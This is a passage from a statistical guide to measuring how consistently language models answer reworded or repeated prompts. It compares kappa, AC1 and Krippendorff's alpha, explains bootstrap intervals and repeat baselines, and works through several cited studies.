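Kappa needs several items with different answers. For a single question, it is undefined if all the answers match and −1/(n − 1) otherwise. For question 3 above, with three "agree" and one "neutral", P is 0.5, P_e is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa is −0.125/0.375 = −0.33. Question 5 alone also gives −0.33, although its answers are less stable, so the researcher should report P_i for a single question instead.

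Kappa compares the variation within items with the variation across all the answers, so if the items barely differ from each other, the versions can show little agreement beyond chance. Landis and Koch (1977) note in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* that kappa is directly analogous to the intraclass correlation, a reliability measure for numerical scores.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, these differences come from the 460 dilemmas used in each language, while in the vote predictions by Ahnert and colleagues they come from the simulated people.

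The choice of people can change kappa a great deal even if the model is equally unstable for each of them. Suppose a model has a usual answer for each person, either Clinton or Trump, and each version of the prompt produces that answer with probability 0.9 and the other candidate with probability 0.1. Any two versions then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whoever the people are.

| People whose usual answer is Clinton | Clinton's share of all answers | P_e | Kappa |
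|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.705 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 |

A study that simulates a politically mixed sample will therefore report a higher kappa than one that simulates mostly Democrats. To compare two models, researchers should have both simulate the same people answering the same questions.

The categories also need to mean the same thing for every item. A questionnaire might have some questions about importance and others about agreement, both on a scale from 1 to 4. Pooling the answers would treat "very important" and "strongly agree" as the same category, so it is better to calculate kappa separately for each type of scale.

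### Verbal labels for kappa

Many studies describe their results with labels from Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |

The five-question example, at 0.52, would be "moderate". But Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one data set. In it, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, reviewed the same patient records and judged how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. They chose from four classes and agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa is about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, so both count as "fair".

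This example doesn't show what level of agreement is good enough for a language model. Ahnert and colleagues highlight kappas of at least 0.4 and at least 0.6, which are close to two of the old boundaries. In the table of simulated voters, the first two samples would count as "substantial" and "fair", although the model is equally unstable for every person in both.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the measurement will be used. A kappa of 0.6 might be acceptable for estimating an average over thousands of tweets but not for reporting a model's opinion on one issue. Readers learn more from the kappa value, reported with P and P_e, than from a label such as "good".

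### An interval from resampled items

With different questions, the same model would have produced a somewhat different kappa. The bootstrap, a general statistical method, estimates how different by resampling the items in the study:

1. Draw N items at random from the N items, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all n of its answers.
2. Calculate kappa for the new set, including a new P_e.
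3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. These are the ends of a 95% interval.

With five items there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so we can go through them all. In 33 draws every answer is the same and kappa is undefined. The rest give an interval from −0.11 to 1.00, which includes values under all six of Landis and Koch's labels. Five items are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to draw conclusions about a model.

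A simulation by Gwet helps show how many items a study needs. He simulated seven raters sorting 3,500 subjects into five categories, with a true kappa of 0.56, and drew 100,000 samples of each size. The spread of his results suggests that a 95% interval would extend about 0.19 on either side of the estimate with 10 subjects and about 0.08 with 50. Small samples also gave slightly low estimates, averaging 0.53 with 10 subjects.

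Resampling single answers instead of whole items gives the wrong interval. If the researcher draws 20 answers from the common pool and distributes them among the five questions, the answers are no longer linked to the questions they came from, and kappa will usually be close to 0 however stable the model is.

Drawing four answers with replacement from within each question keeps answers with their question but exaggerates agreement, because the same answer can be drawn twice and match itself. For question 5, where two versions said "agree" and two "disagree", the observed agreement is 0.333, but the average across resamples is 0.5. Over all five questions, the observed agreement is 0.767 and the average across resamples is 0.825. This method also uses the same five questions every time, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

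Standard error formulas are faster than the bootstrap, but several have been wrong or misused. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected earlier formulas for two raters. Fleiss's 1971 formula for many raters was also incorrect, and he and two colleagues replaced it in 1979.

The 1979 formula assumes that all answers are random, so it is suitable for testing whether kappa differs from 0, but not for an interval around any other value. In Gwet's simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time. Intervals from his own formula, which uses the variation between subjects, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. For the five-question example, the standard error is 0.16 with the 1979 formula and 0.30 with Gwet's. According to Gwet, SPSS and the R package rel used the 1979 formula as of 2020, so researchers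 should check which formula their software uses before they report its interval.

Sometimes the unit to resample is larger than an item. Ahnert and colleagues also had models answer seven questions for each of 500 participants in another American survey. A model's answers for the same participant are likely to be related, so a researcher who analyses all seven questions together should resample participants, keeping each participant's answers to every version of all seven questions together.

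The interval reflects variation only in whatever the researcher resampled. Resampling 4,270 simulated voters will give a very narrow interval, but it describes how kappa might vary with other voters, not with other questions. The interval also treats the versions as fixed. If all the paraphrases stay close to the original wording, resampling the items won't show how the model would respond to paraphrases that differ more.

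## Where kappa misleads, and the alternatives

Kappa can fall when one answer becomes more common, even if the model is no less stable, as in the simulated voter example. Statisticians have proposed coefficients that avoid this problem, but some of them give high scores to a model that ignores the questions.

### Skewed answers

In the five-question example, the model answered "disagree" to all four versions of question 4. Suppose it had answered "agree" to all four instead. It would be just as consistent on that question, so observed agreement would stay at 0.767. But the 20 answers would now consist of 17 "agree", 1 "neutral" and 2 "disagree", which raises chance agreement from 0.515 to:

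P_e = 0.85² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.735

Kappa falls from 0.52 to (0.767 − 0.735)/(1 − 0.735) = 0.12.

The reason is easier to see if we write the formula in terms of disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (1 − P)/(1 − P_e)

The model's answers disagree in 23.3% of pairs in both cases. In the original example, random answers would disagree in 48.5% of pairs, so the model disagrees with itself about half as often as expected by chance. After the change, random answers would disagree in only 26.5% of pairs, so the model's disagreement rate is 88% of the rate expected by chance.

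*Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* traces the problem to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti on two raters and two categories. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example in which two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but chance agreement is 94.56%, so Scott's pi (the same as Fleiss's kappa for two raters) is −0.03.

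The skew doesn't have to be this strong. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots for Cohen's kappa, the effect becomes evident once the more common category makes up more than 60% of cases.

This is a problem when comparing models, even on the same questions. The two versions of the five-question example could come from two different models. Rewording changes their answers equally often, but a ranking by kappa would put one model far above the other only because the higher-ranked model disagrees with question 4. If large models give more varied answers than small ones, their kappa can be higher even if their answers are no more stable.

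Calculating kappa separately for each category helps, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends. To do this for "agree", the researcher merges the other answers into a single category and applies the usual formula. In the example, the change to question 4 lowers kappa from 0.49 to 0.08 for "agree" and from 0.68 to 0.26 for "disagree". For "neutral" it stays at −0.05, because the model gave that answer only once and no other answer could match it.

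### When kappa is undefined

Kappa is undefined when a model gives the same answer every time, but a single different answer gives it a value. With 19 "agree" answers and one "neutral", P is 0.90, P_e is 0.905 and kappa is −0.05.

A script can hide this problem by skipping undefined values when it averages kappa over several models, which leaves out the models with the most uniform answers. Gwet avoided undefined values in a simulation by replacing a P_e of 1 with 0.99999. Kappa then becomes 0.00001/0.00001 = 1, so a model that always answers "agree" would get a perfect score.

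It is better to report kappa as undefined and state the answer the model gave. Negated statements can then help show whether the model is ignoring the questions or really agrees with all of them.

### Three other coefficients

Randolph's free-marginal kappa, Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha all use the formula (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e), but each estimates chance agreement, P_e, differently. In the table, q is the number of answer options, p_j is the share of answers in category j, m_j is the number of answers in that category, and M is the total number of answers.

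| Coefficient | Chance agreement, P_e | Original example | Question 4 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | sum of p_j² | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 1/q | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AC1 | sum of p_j(1 − p_j), divided by q − 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Nominal alpha | sum of m_j(m_j − 1), divided by M(M − 1) | 0.54 | 0.16 |

**Free-marginal kappa** extends the S coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein to any number of raters. With three options, it is (0.767 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.65. The formula doesn't use the model's actual answer frequencies, so the change to question 4 doesn't change the result.

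**AC1** assumes that raters guess only some of the time. With two categories, Gwet assumes that raters agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. How often raters guess can't be observed, so he estimates the probability that at least one is guessing from how evenly the answers are spread. If a share p of the answers falls in one category, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every answer is the same. Multiplying by one half gives P_e = 2p(1 − p), and the formula in the table extends this to more categories. In the original example, P_e is (1 − 0.515)/2 = 0.2425. After the change it falls to (1 − 0.735)/2 = 0.1325, so AC1 rises.

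**Krippendorff's alpha** for nominal categories is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa, but it estimates chance agreement by drawing two answers from the pool without putting the first one back. In the original example, P_e is (13 × 12 + 1 × 0 + 6 × 5)/(20 × 19) = 0.489, and alpha is 0.54. When no answers are missing, alpha equals kappa + (1 − kappa)/M, where M is the total number of answers, so the difference is negligible in large studies. Like kappa, alpha falls when the answers are skewed toward one category. Unlike kappa, it can handle missing answers, so one invalid reply doesn't remove a whole item, and it can account for distances on a scale.

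### Is the fall a defect?

Gwet regards the fall in kappa as a defect. He argues that kappa overstates chance agreement when most ratings are the same, because it treats every rating as a possible guess. He tested this in a simulation in which 95% of the cases were positive and each of two raters guessed 5% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi underestimated the true reliability, as he defined it, by 32% to 40%, while AC1 was off by less than 1%.

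In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) reply that this result is unsurprising, because Gwet derived his "true" value from the same assumptions as AC1. They argue that kappa should fall when one answer dominates, since high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. They also point out that Gwet's chance agreement for two categories, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters would *disagree*.

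In one example, two raters each rate 90% of the cases positive and agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible, because each rater gives only 10% negative ratings, so they can disagree on at most 20% of the cases. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 is very close to the observed agreement when the raters agree on only one of the two categories, which means it makes almost no correction for chance in that situation.

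The random model with the 90% preference for "agree", whose answers match 82% of the time, has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78. A model whose answers also match 82% of the time but are split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" has an AC1 of 0.64. AC1 therefore gives a higher score to the model that ignores the questions than to the one that responds to them.

Gwet's assumption that guesses are spread evenly over the options fits poorly for models that tend to say "agree" or "No" to everything. A dominant answer from such a model is weak evidence that it understood the questions.

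A kappa of 0.12 doesn't show that a model is unstable either. In the changed example, the only two "disagree" answers are on question 5, where the model's answers are evenly split, so it doesn't reliably disagree with any question. The researcher cannot tell whether it would reliably disagree with a question that warranted it. Switching to AC1 would not answer this, but adding questions that call for different answers might.

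Observed agreement is the better measure of how often rewording will change an answer. Kappa is more useful for checking whether the answers distinguish one item from another. AC1 adds little to these two, and it is easy to misread when described with Landis and Koch's labels, which Vach and Gerke advise against. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three raters made 1,170 decisions each. Fleiss's kappa was 0.61 and AC1 was 0.89 for the same data, so switching from kappa to AC1 changes the label from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

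### High agreement with a low kappa: a transport study

In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a 2025 model, labelled 96 transport papers. Kappa is calculated the same way for these raters as for versions of a prompt. One label recorded whether the researchers shared a data repository, and another whether their paper cited or linked to a public dataset.

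All three raters agreed on the repository label for 91.7% of the papers and on the citation label for 69.8%. But Fleiss's kappa was lower for the repository label (0.40) than for the citation label (0.52).

These percentages count only papers on which all three raters agreed, whereas the P in Fleiss's formula counts agreeing pairs of raters. Ji and colleagues also published the agreement for each pair and each rater's share of "yes" labels, which are enough to calculate the remaining figures.

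| | Data repository | Data citation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" labels | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| All three raters agree | 91.7% | 69.8% |
| Observed agreement, P | 0.944 | 0.799 |
| Chance agreement, P_e | 0.908 | 0.578 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The choice of coefficient decides which label looks more reliable. Here the low kappa reveals a real problem. One person found a repository in eight papers, while the other person and the model each found repositories in three. The published figures imply that any two of the three raters said "yes" to the same paper only twice. They agreed that most papers had no repository, but not on which papers did. An AC1 of 0.94 would badly mislead anyone who wants a list of papers with shared data.

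Skew also makes kappa more sensitive to small changes in agreement. If P_e stays the same, a rise of one percentage point in P raises kappa by 0.11 for the repository label but by 0.02 for the citation label. When Ji and colleagues ran the model ten times on the same papers, the share of papers on which all three raters agreed about the repository label had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while kappa's was 0.04.

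### Judges that barely use the scale

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) used language models to judge 90 astronomy research questions against papers published later. Each model chose one of four labels for the outcome, such as "answered", and one of five for the question's premise, such as "refuted" or "still plausible". Fleiss's kappa among three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 from 2025 and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) was 0.38 for the outcome and 0.03 for the premise.

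The second figure is low partly because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rarely chose any label other than "still plausible". GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 87 of the 90 premises and GPT-4o for 78, so the two must have agreed on at least 75 premises (87 + 78 − 90), or 83%, even though such a low kappa suggests that the judges had almost nothing in common.

Mao acknowledges that it is convenient for an author to blame the judges that disagree with the main one, GPT-4.1. Human annotators could not settle whether those judges were at fault, because the two sets of human labels agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 for both the outcome and the premise.

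Two judges can also have a high kappa when they rarely use some of the labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the outcome, but they chose "answered" only two and four times, compared with 25 times for GPT-4.1. Mao suggests that they shared a cautious default. That can't fully explain their agreement, because two judges that merely had the same favourite label would have a kappa near 0. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo also sorted the questions similarly, but mostly into two groups instead of four.

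Mao recommends publishing how often a judge used each label and treating a run as failed if the judge gave nearly every item the same label. Publishing label frequencies suits any stability test, but the failure rule is too strict for opinion questions, where nearly uniform answers may be the model's actual position.

### Ordered scales

Ordinary kappa ignores how far an answer has moved. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, proposed a version for two raters that gives larger disagreements more weight:

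weighted kappa = 1 − (average weighted disagreement observed)/(average weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a disagreement as the number of steps between the two answers, so a move from 4 to 5 counts as 1 and a move from 1 to 5 counts as 4. Quadratic weights square the number of steps, which gives 1 and 16.

For more than two versions, researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha with a measure of distance. They divide the average distance between answers to the same item by the average distance between all pairs of answers in the pool, then subtract the result from one. The interval form uses the squared difference between the answers' numbers and assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size. Barrie and colleagues used this form when a model placed British party manifestos on an ideology scale from 1 to 10.

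The ordinal form uses only the order of the options. To find the distance between two options, the researcher counts the answers on those options and any between them, subtracts half of the answers on the two options themselves, and squares the result. A step between two rarely used options therefore counts less than a step between two common ones.

In the earlier test about the importance of family, friends and so on, the model's recoded answers for religion were 4, 4, 4 and 1. Suppose the last answer had been 3, one step from the others rather than three.

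| Last answer on religion | Fleiss's kappa | Ordinal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Fleiss's kappa hardly changes, while both forms of alpha rise by about 0.3. The model still changes its answer on four of the six items, so an alpha of 0.84 doesn't mean its exact answers are stable.

Weighting doesn't remove the effect of skew. If nearly all answers are 4 or 5, the distances expected by chance are small too, and a few one-step changes can produce a low alpha. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2, a weighted form of AC1, as suitable for ordered data. Refusals have no place on the scale, so the researcher has to count them separately with any of these coefficients.

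### Which version changes the answers

Fleiss's kappa pools the answers from all versions, so it can't distinguish answers that change in both directions from answers that all move the same way. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's kappa compares two versions at a time and allows for different answer frequencies in each. Cohen's kappa can therefore show which pairs of versions disagree, but it can also make a one-sided shift look less serious.

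Suppose two models answer 100 items, first with the original scale and then with the scale reversed. Both change their answer on 40 items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" on the original scale | 70 | 70 |
| "Agree" on the reversed scale | 70 | 30 |
| Items that change from "agree" to "disagree" | 20 | 40 |
| Items that change from "disagree" to "agree" | 20 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
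| Fleiss's kappa | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Reversing the scale clearly pushes model B towards "disagree", but both kappas are higher for B than for model A. The shift makes B's pooled answers more even (50% "agree"), which lowers Fleiss's chance agreement from 0.58 to 0.50. Cohen's chance agreement falls further, to 0.42, because it is calculated from each version's own share of "agree" answers. This is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. The first two rows of the table show the shift much more clearly than either coefficient.

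Four versions give six pairs to compare. In the test about importance, the version with the reversed list matches the other versions on 56% of the items on average, while the original matches the others on 78%. This suggests that the order of the list is the main source of disagreement, although six items are too few to be sure. Averaging the six pairwise kappas, as Conger proposed in 1980, would hide this difference between versions again.

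Answer frequencies can also show that a model has stopped using an option. Mao replaced the names of the outcome labels with neutral codes such as L1 and kept their definitions. The labels GPT-4.1 then assigned had a kappa of 0.57 with its original ones. The model never used the code for "posed but open", the label for questions that other scientists had raised but not resolved, and kappa alone doesn't show this.

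### Scales of different length

Researchers should not compare kappas from scales with different numbers of options, because merging options can change kappa even when the model's replies stay the same. The answers about importance have a kappa of 0.53 on the four-point scale. If we merge "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not important at all", observed agreement rises from 0.667 to 0.833 and kappa rises to 0.625.

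Merging can also lower kappa. If a model's answers switch only between the two middle options, merging removes none of the disagreements but raises chance agreement.

Like S, free-marginal kappa and AC1 rise if the researcher adds options the model never uses. Adding an unused fourth option to the original five-question example raises free-marginal kappa from 0.65 to 0.69 and AC1 from 0.69 to 0.72. Fleiss's kappa and alpha stay the same.

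If the questions are the same, a researcher comparing a long scale with a short one can merge the long scale's options until the two scales match. The merged answers still don't show how the model would have answered on the short scale.

### What to report

A stability test should report at least:

- the number of items, versions and answer options, and the share of invalid replies in each version
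- observed agreement, averaged over pairs of versions
- the flip rate, which is the share of items whose recoded answer changes in at least one version
- how often the model gave each answer, separately for each version
- Fleiss's kappa, with chance agreement and an interval from resampled items
- observed agreement for each pair of versions or each type of change
- for ordered scales, ordinal alpha and the number of changes of one step, two steps and so on.

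The flip rate and observed agreement can give different impressions. In the original five-question example, the flip rate is 40%, although 77% of the pairs match. Adding versions can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions. "Percentage agreement" could mean either the share of matching pairs or the share of items with no changes, so the researcher should state which.

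## Separating the effect of wording from random variation

A model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt, so if its answers to a question and a paraphrase differ, the wording may not be the cause. To find out, the researcher needs to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Many systems pick each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likely tokens. If "agree" has a probability of 0.8 at the chosen temperature, the model will give another answer a fifth of the time. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

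Greedy decoding removes the random choice, but answers can still vary. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user's prompt can be in a different batch each time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling.

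Sending prompts one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some systems store their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them later, which also changes the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines these systems. Some software gives the same result in any batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt it.

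### Random variation lowers kappa

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of the questions with probability 0.8 and to the other half with probability 0.2, however the researcher words them. Two answers to the same question then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Half of all answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.5, and:

kappa = (0.68 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.36

Sending the original prompt repeatedly would give a kappa of 0.36, the same as sending paraphrases. A researcher who tested only paraphrases might therefore mistake random variation for sensitivity to wording.

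The flip rate is even easier to misread, because it rises with the number of calls. This model changes its answer on 32% of the questions in two calls and on 59% in four (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). If the researcher compared four paraphrases with two runs of one prompt, wording would seem to affect another 27% of the questions. A fair comparison uses the same number of calls for the paraphrases as for the single prompt.

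### Measuring a repeat baseline

The repeat baseline is the agreement a model reaches when the researcher sends it the identical prompt several times. To separate it from the effect of wording, the researcher can:

1. Send every version of every item at least twice, each time in a new conversation. Sending the calls in random order keeps a change in server load from affecting one version more than another.
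2. Recode the answers, then find the share of matching pairs among answers to the same version. The average over versions and items is the repeat baseline.
3. Find the share of matching pairs among answers to different versions of the same item, and average it over the items.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. Resampling whole items, with all their answers, gives an interval for this gap.

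To turn both averages into kappas, the researcher should use the same chance agreement for each, calculated from all the answers together.

The table shows what to expect from the model above if a paraphrase has no effect, weakens its preferences or reverses some of them.

| Effect of the paraphrase | Original sent twice | Paraphrase sent twice | Original and paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
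| None | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Probabilities of "yes" move from 0.8 to 0.6 and from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 swap on a tenth of the questions | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.644 | 0.036 |

The second row shows why every version needs its own repeats. The average baseline is 0.60, which gives a gap of 0.04. If the researcher had repeated only the original, the gap would have appeared to be 0.12, because the paraphrase also made the answers more random.

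The gap can also understate the effect of wording. With two answer options, it equals the square of the change in probability, averaged over the questions. A shift of 20 percentage points on every question lowers agreement by only 4 points, and a shift of 10 points lowers it by 1. A gap near zero rules out large effects of wording but not small ones. The last two rows show that very different effects can produce almost the same gap.

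### What greedy decoding, majority answers and distributions hide

Researchers often try to remove the random variation instead of measuring it. With greedy decoding, the model in the table would have a kappa of 1 in each of the first two rows, since 0.6 and 0.8 both lead to "yes". The researcher would miss the weaker preferences. But a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a change of answer.

Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models label statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative, ten times each at temperature zero. Krippendorff's alpha across the ten runs averaged 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an older model, but was close to 1 for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024.

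Another approach is to repeat each prompt and keep the most common answer. With five calls per version, the majority answer in the 0.8 and 0.2 example would match the model's usual answer 94% of the time. Kappa between two versions would rise from 0.36 to 0.78, even though the model is the same. The higher figure is correct for a project that will always use five calls, but misleading for one that will use a single call. Majority answers aren't necessarily more accurate. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared the models' labels with those of human coders, majority labels agreed with the humans no better overall than labels from single runs.

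Taking the majority answer across versions is worse for a stability test, because it gives every version the same answer, so the flip rate is zero whatever the model does.

A researcher can also compare how often each answer occurs under each version. This would reveal the shift from 0.8 to 0.6 directly, but it needs many calls. If the true probability is 0.8 under both versions, the shares of "yes" in two sets of ten calls will still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. Token probabilities avoid this sampling error where they are available, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses them to study variation between identical runs. Comparing distributions can also make a model look stable when its individual answers are not. If a model answers "yes" half the time under both versions, the distributions match, although each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

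### Prompt Stability Scoring

Barrie and colleagues combine a repeat baseline with a paraphrase test in a procedure called Prompt Stability Scoring, which their Python package *promptstability* automates. It works as follows:

1. **Repeated runs.** The model labels the same texts 30 times with one prompt. After each run, the software calculates alpha across all the runs so far, which shows when the estimate has settled. It also calculates alpha between each run and the one before.
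2. **Paraphrased prompts.** A separate model called PEGASUS writes ten paraphrases of the instruction, leaving the required reply format unchanged. The model labels the same texts with each paraphrase, and the software calculates alpha across them. It then repeats this with PEGASUS at higher temperatures, where the paraphrases become more varied and may drift in meaning. Barrie and colleagues treat the low temperatures as the main test and the high ones as a stress test.
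3. **Bootstrap intervals.** The software calculates a 95% bootstrap interval for each alpha.

For the paraphrase test, the body of the article describes resampling whole texts, but the appendix describes resampling individual labels, which is what the software does. Resampling individual labels gives the wrong interval, as it does for kappa, so resampling whole texts is safer.

In their main tests, Barrie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 0.1 on twelve tasks, with up to 500 texts each. Agreement across repeated runs was high for most tasks. It was lowest when the model guessed people's votes from short profiles that left out their party and ideology. Agreement across paraphrases was also low on this task, but the wording was not the only cause, since the model's answers also varied across runs of the same prompt.

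The model was more consistent when it sorted survey responses by the most important issue they named. Its answers agreed well across repeated runs, but not across paraphrased prompts. Agreement improved sharply in both tests after the researchers removed replies in the wrong format, so the paraphrases had mostly affected whether the model followed the format rather than which issue it chose.

The procedure repeats only the original prompt, so a paraphrase that makes answers more random can look like one that changes the preferred answer. Running a few of the paraphrases repeatedly as well would help. This would probably be affordable, since the full set of about 3.1 million labels cost roughly $158, and a 2% sample showed the same basic trends for most datasets.

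### Repeating and reordering in three closed models

Two studies from October 2026 test recent models by comparing the effect of changing a prompt with a baseline of repeating it unchanged. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) mainly studies how the flip rate and position preference combine in open-weight models. It uses greedy decoding for those models and assumes that repeating a prompt gives the same answer. It cannot assume this for three closed models, so it measures how consistent their answers are when a prompt is repeated.

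Each model answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, with the four options in four different orders. It then answered the same questions in the original order a second time. The table shows how often the answer differed between the two calls with the original order, and how often, on average, it differed between the original order and each of the others.

| Model | Same order sent twice | Two different orders | Flip rate over all four orders |
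|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did. The interval for the difference excluded zero only for GPT-6 Luna. The last column compares four calls instead of two, which makes the effect of order look strong for all three models.

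Order may still affect the other two models. The set has only 535 questions, so 1.7% is about nine changed answers, and small shifts in probability barely alter the agreement between pairs.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested four of these models and three ordinary language models on tasks such as classifying rows of data. They sent each request again unchanged to measure how often the answer differed (the re-send rate), then changed the options or the instructions. The table gives the share of 3,481 row classifications that differed from the model's original answer.

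| Model | Re-sent unchanged | Options reversed | Options renamed A, B, … | Instructions paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| Jev | 4.7% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Clef | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Kev-27B | 0.6% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 22.7% | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| *Ordinary language models* | | | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 13.7% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
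| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 13.6% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 7.4% |

Reversing the options changed 13.6% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers and almost the same share of GPT-6 Luna's. But GPT-6 Luna ran at temperature 1 and changed nearly as many answers when the request stayed the same. Qwen3.8-27B used greedy decoding and rarely changed its answer to an identical request, so the order of the options caused most of its changes.

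OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions never changed its answer when Zhang and colleagues re-sent a classification request, but it was very sensitive to the order of the options. Across the three tasks, 92% to 100% of the answers that changed when the order was reversed moved to the option now listed first. Always giving the same answer to a repeated request is therefore no evidence that a model will ignore option order. Clef's result is weak evidence about order sensitivity because its software sorts the options before the model reads them.

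These rates count invalid replies as changed answers, so some high rates partly reflect invalid replies. For example, when the researchers replaced the option names with synonyms in a fact-checking task, 47.6% of GPT-6 Luna's answers changed, but 43.7% of its replies were invalid.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the rows whose classification changed under at least one of six ways of presenting the table. A single re-send is too low a baseline for six chances to change, so they calculated an upper bound on what random variation could explain:

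1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the re-send rate and k is the number of changes tested. For GPT-6 Luna the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.133)⁶, or 57.5%. Only 42.8% of its classifications changed, so random variation could account for all of them. For Qwen3.8-27B the bound is 6.2%, but 31.8% of its classifications changed. The formula treats every call as equally likely to change the answer. In practice the same borderline rows tend to change repeatedly, so random variation would affect a smaller share of rows than the bound.

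## Stability under paraphrase

Researchers have measured stability under paraphrase with moral dilemmas, opinion questions and questions that have a correct answer. Most of the models in the main studies date from 2022 to 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### A trolley problem in 14 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* asks models which of two sides a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail, such as a boy or an elderly man. GPT-4 wrote the five paraphrases, and two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, answered them at temperature zero in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Zulu and Uyghur. The average Fleiss's kappa was 0.56, and pairs of paraphrases received the same answer about 81% of the time.

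The researchers calculated kappa for pairs of paraphrases instead of once for all five, and they report a single average across both models and all languages. They say the 70B model was more consistent than the 8B model, but the average doesn't show by how much, or whether the models were less stable in Uyghur than in English.

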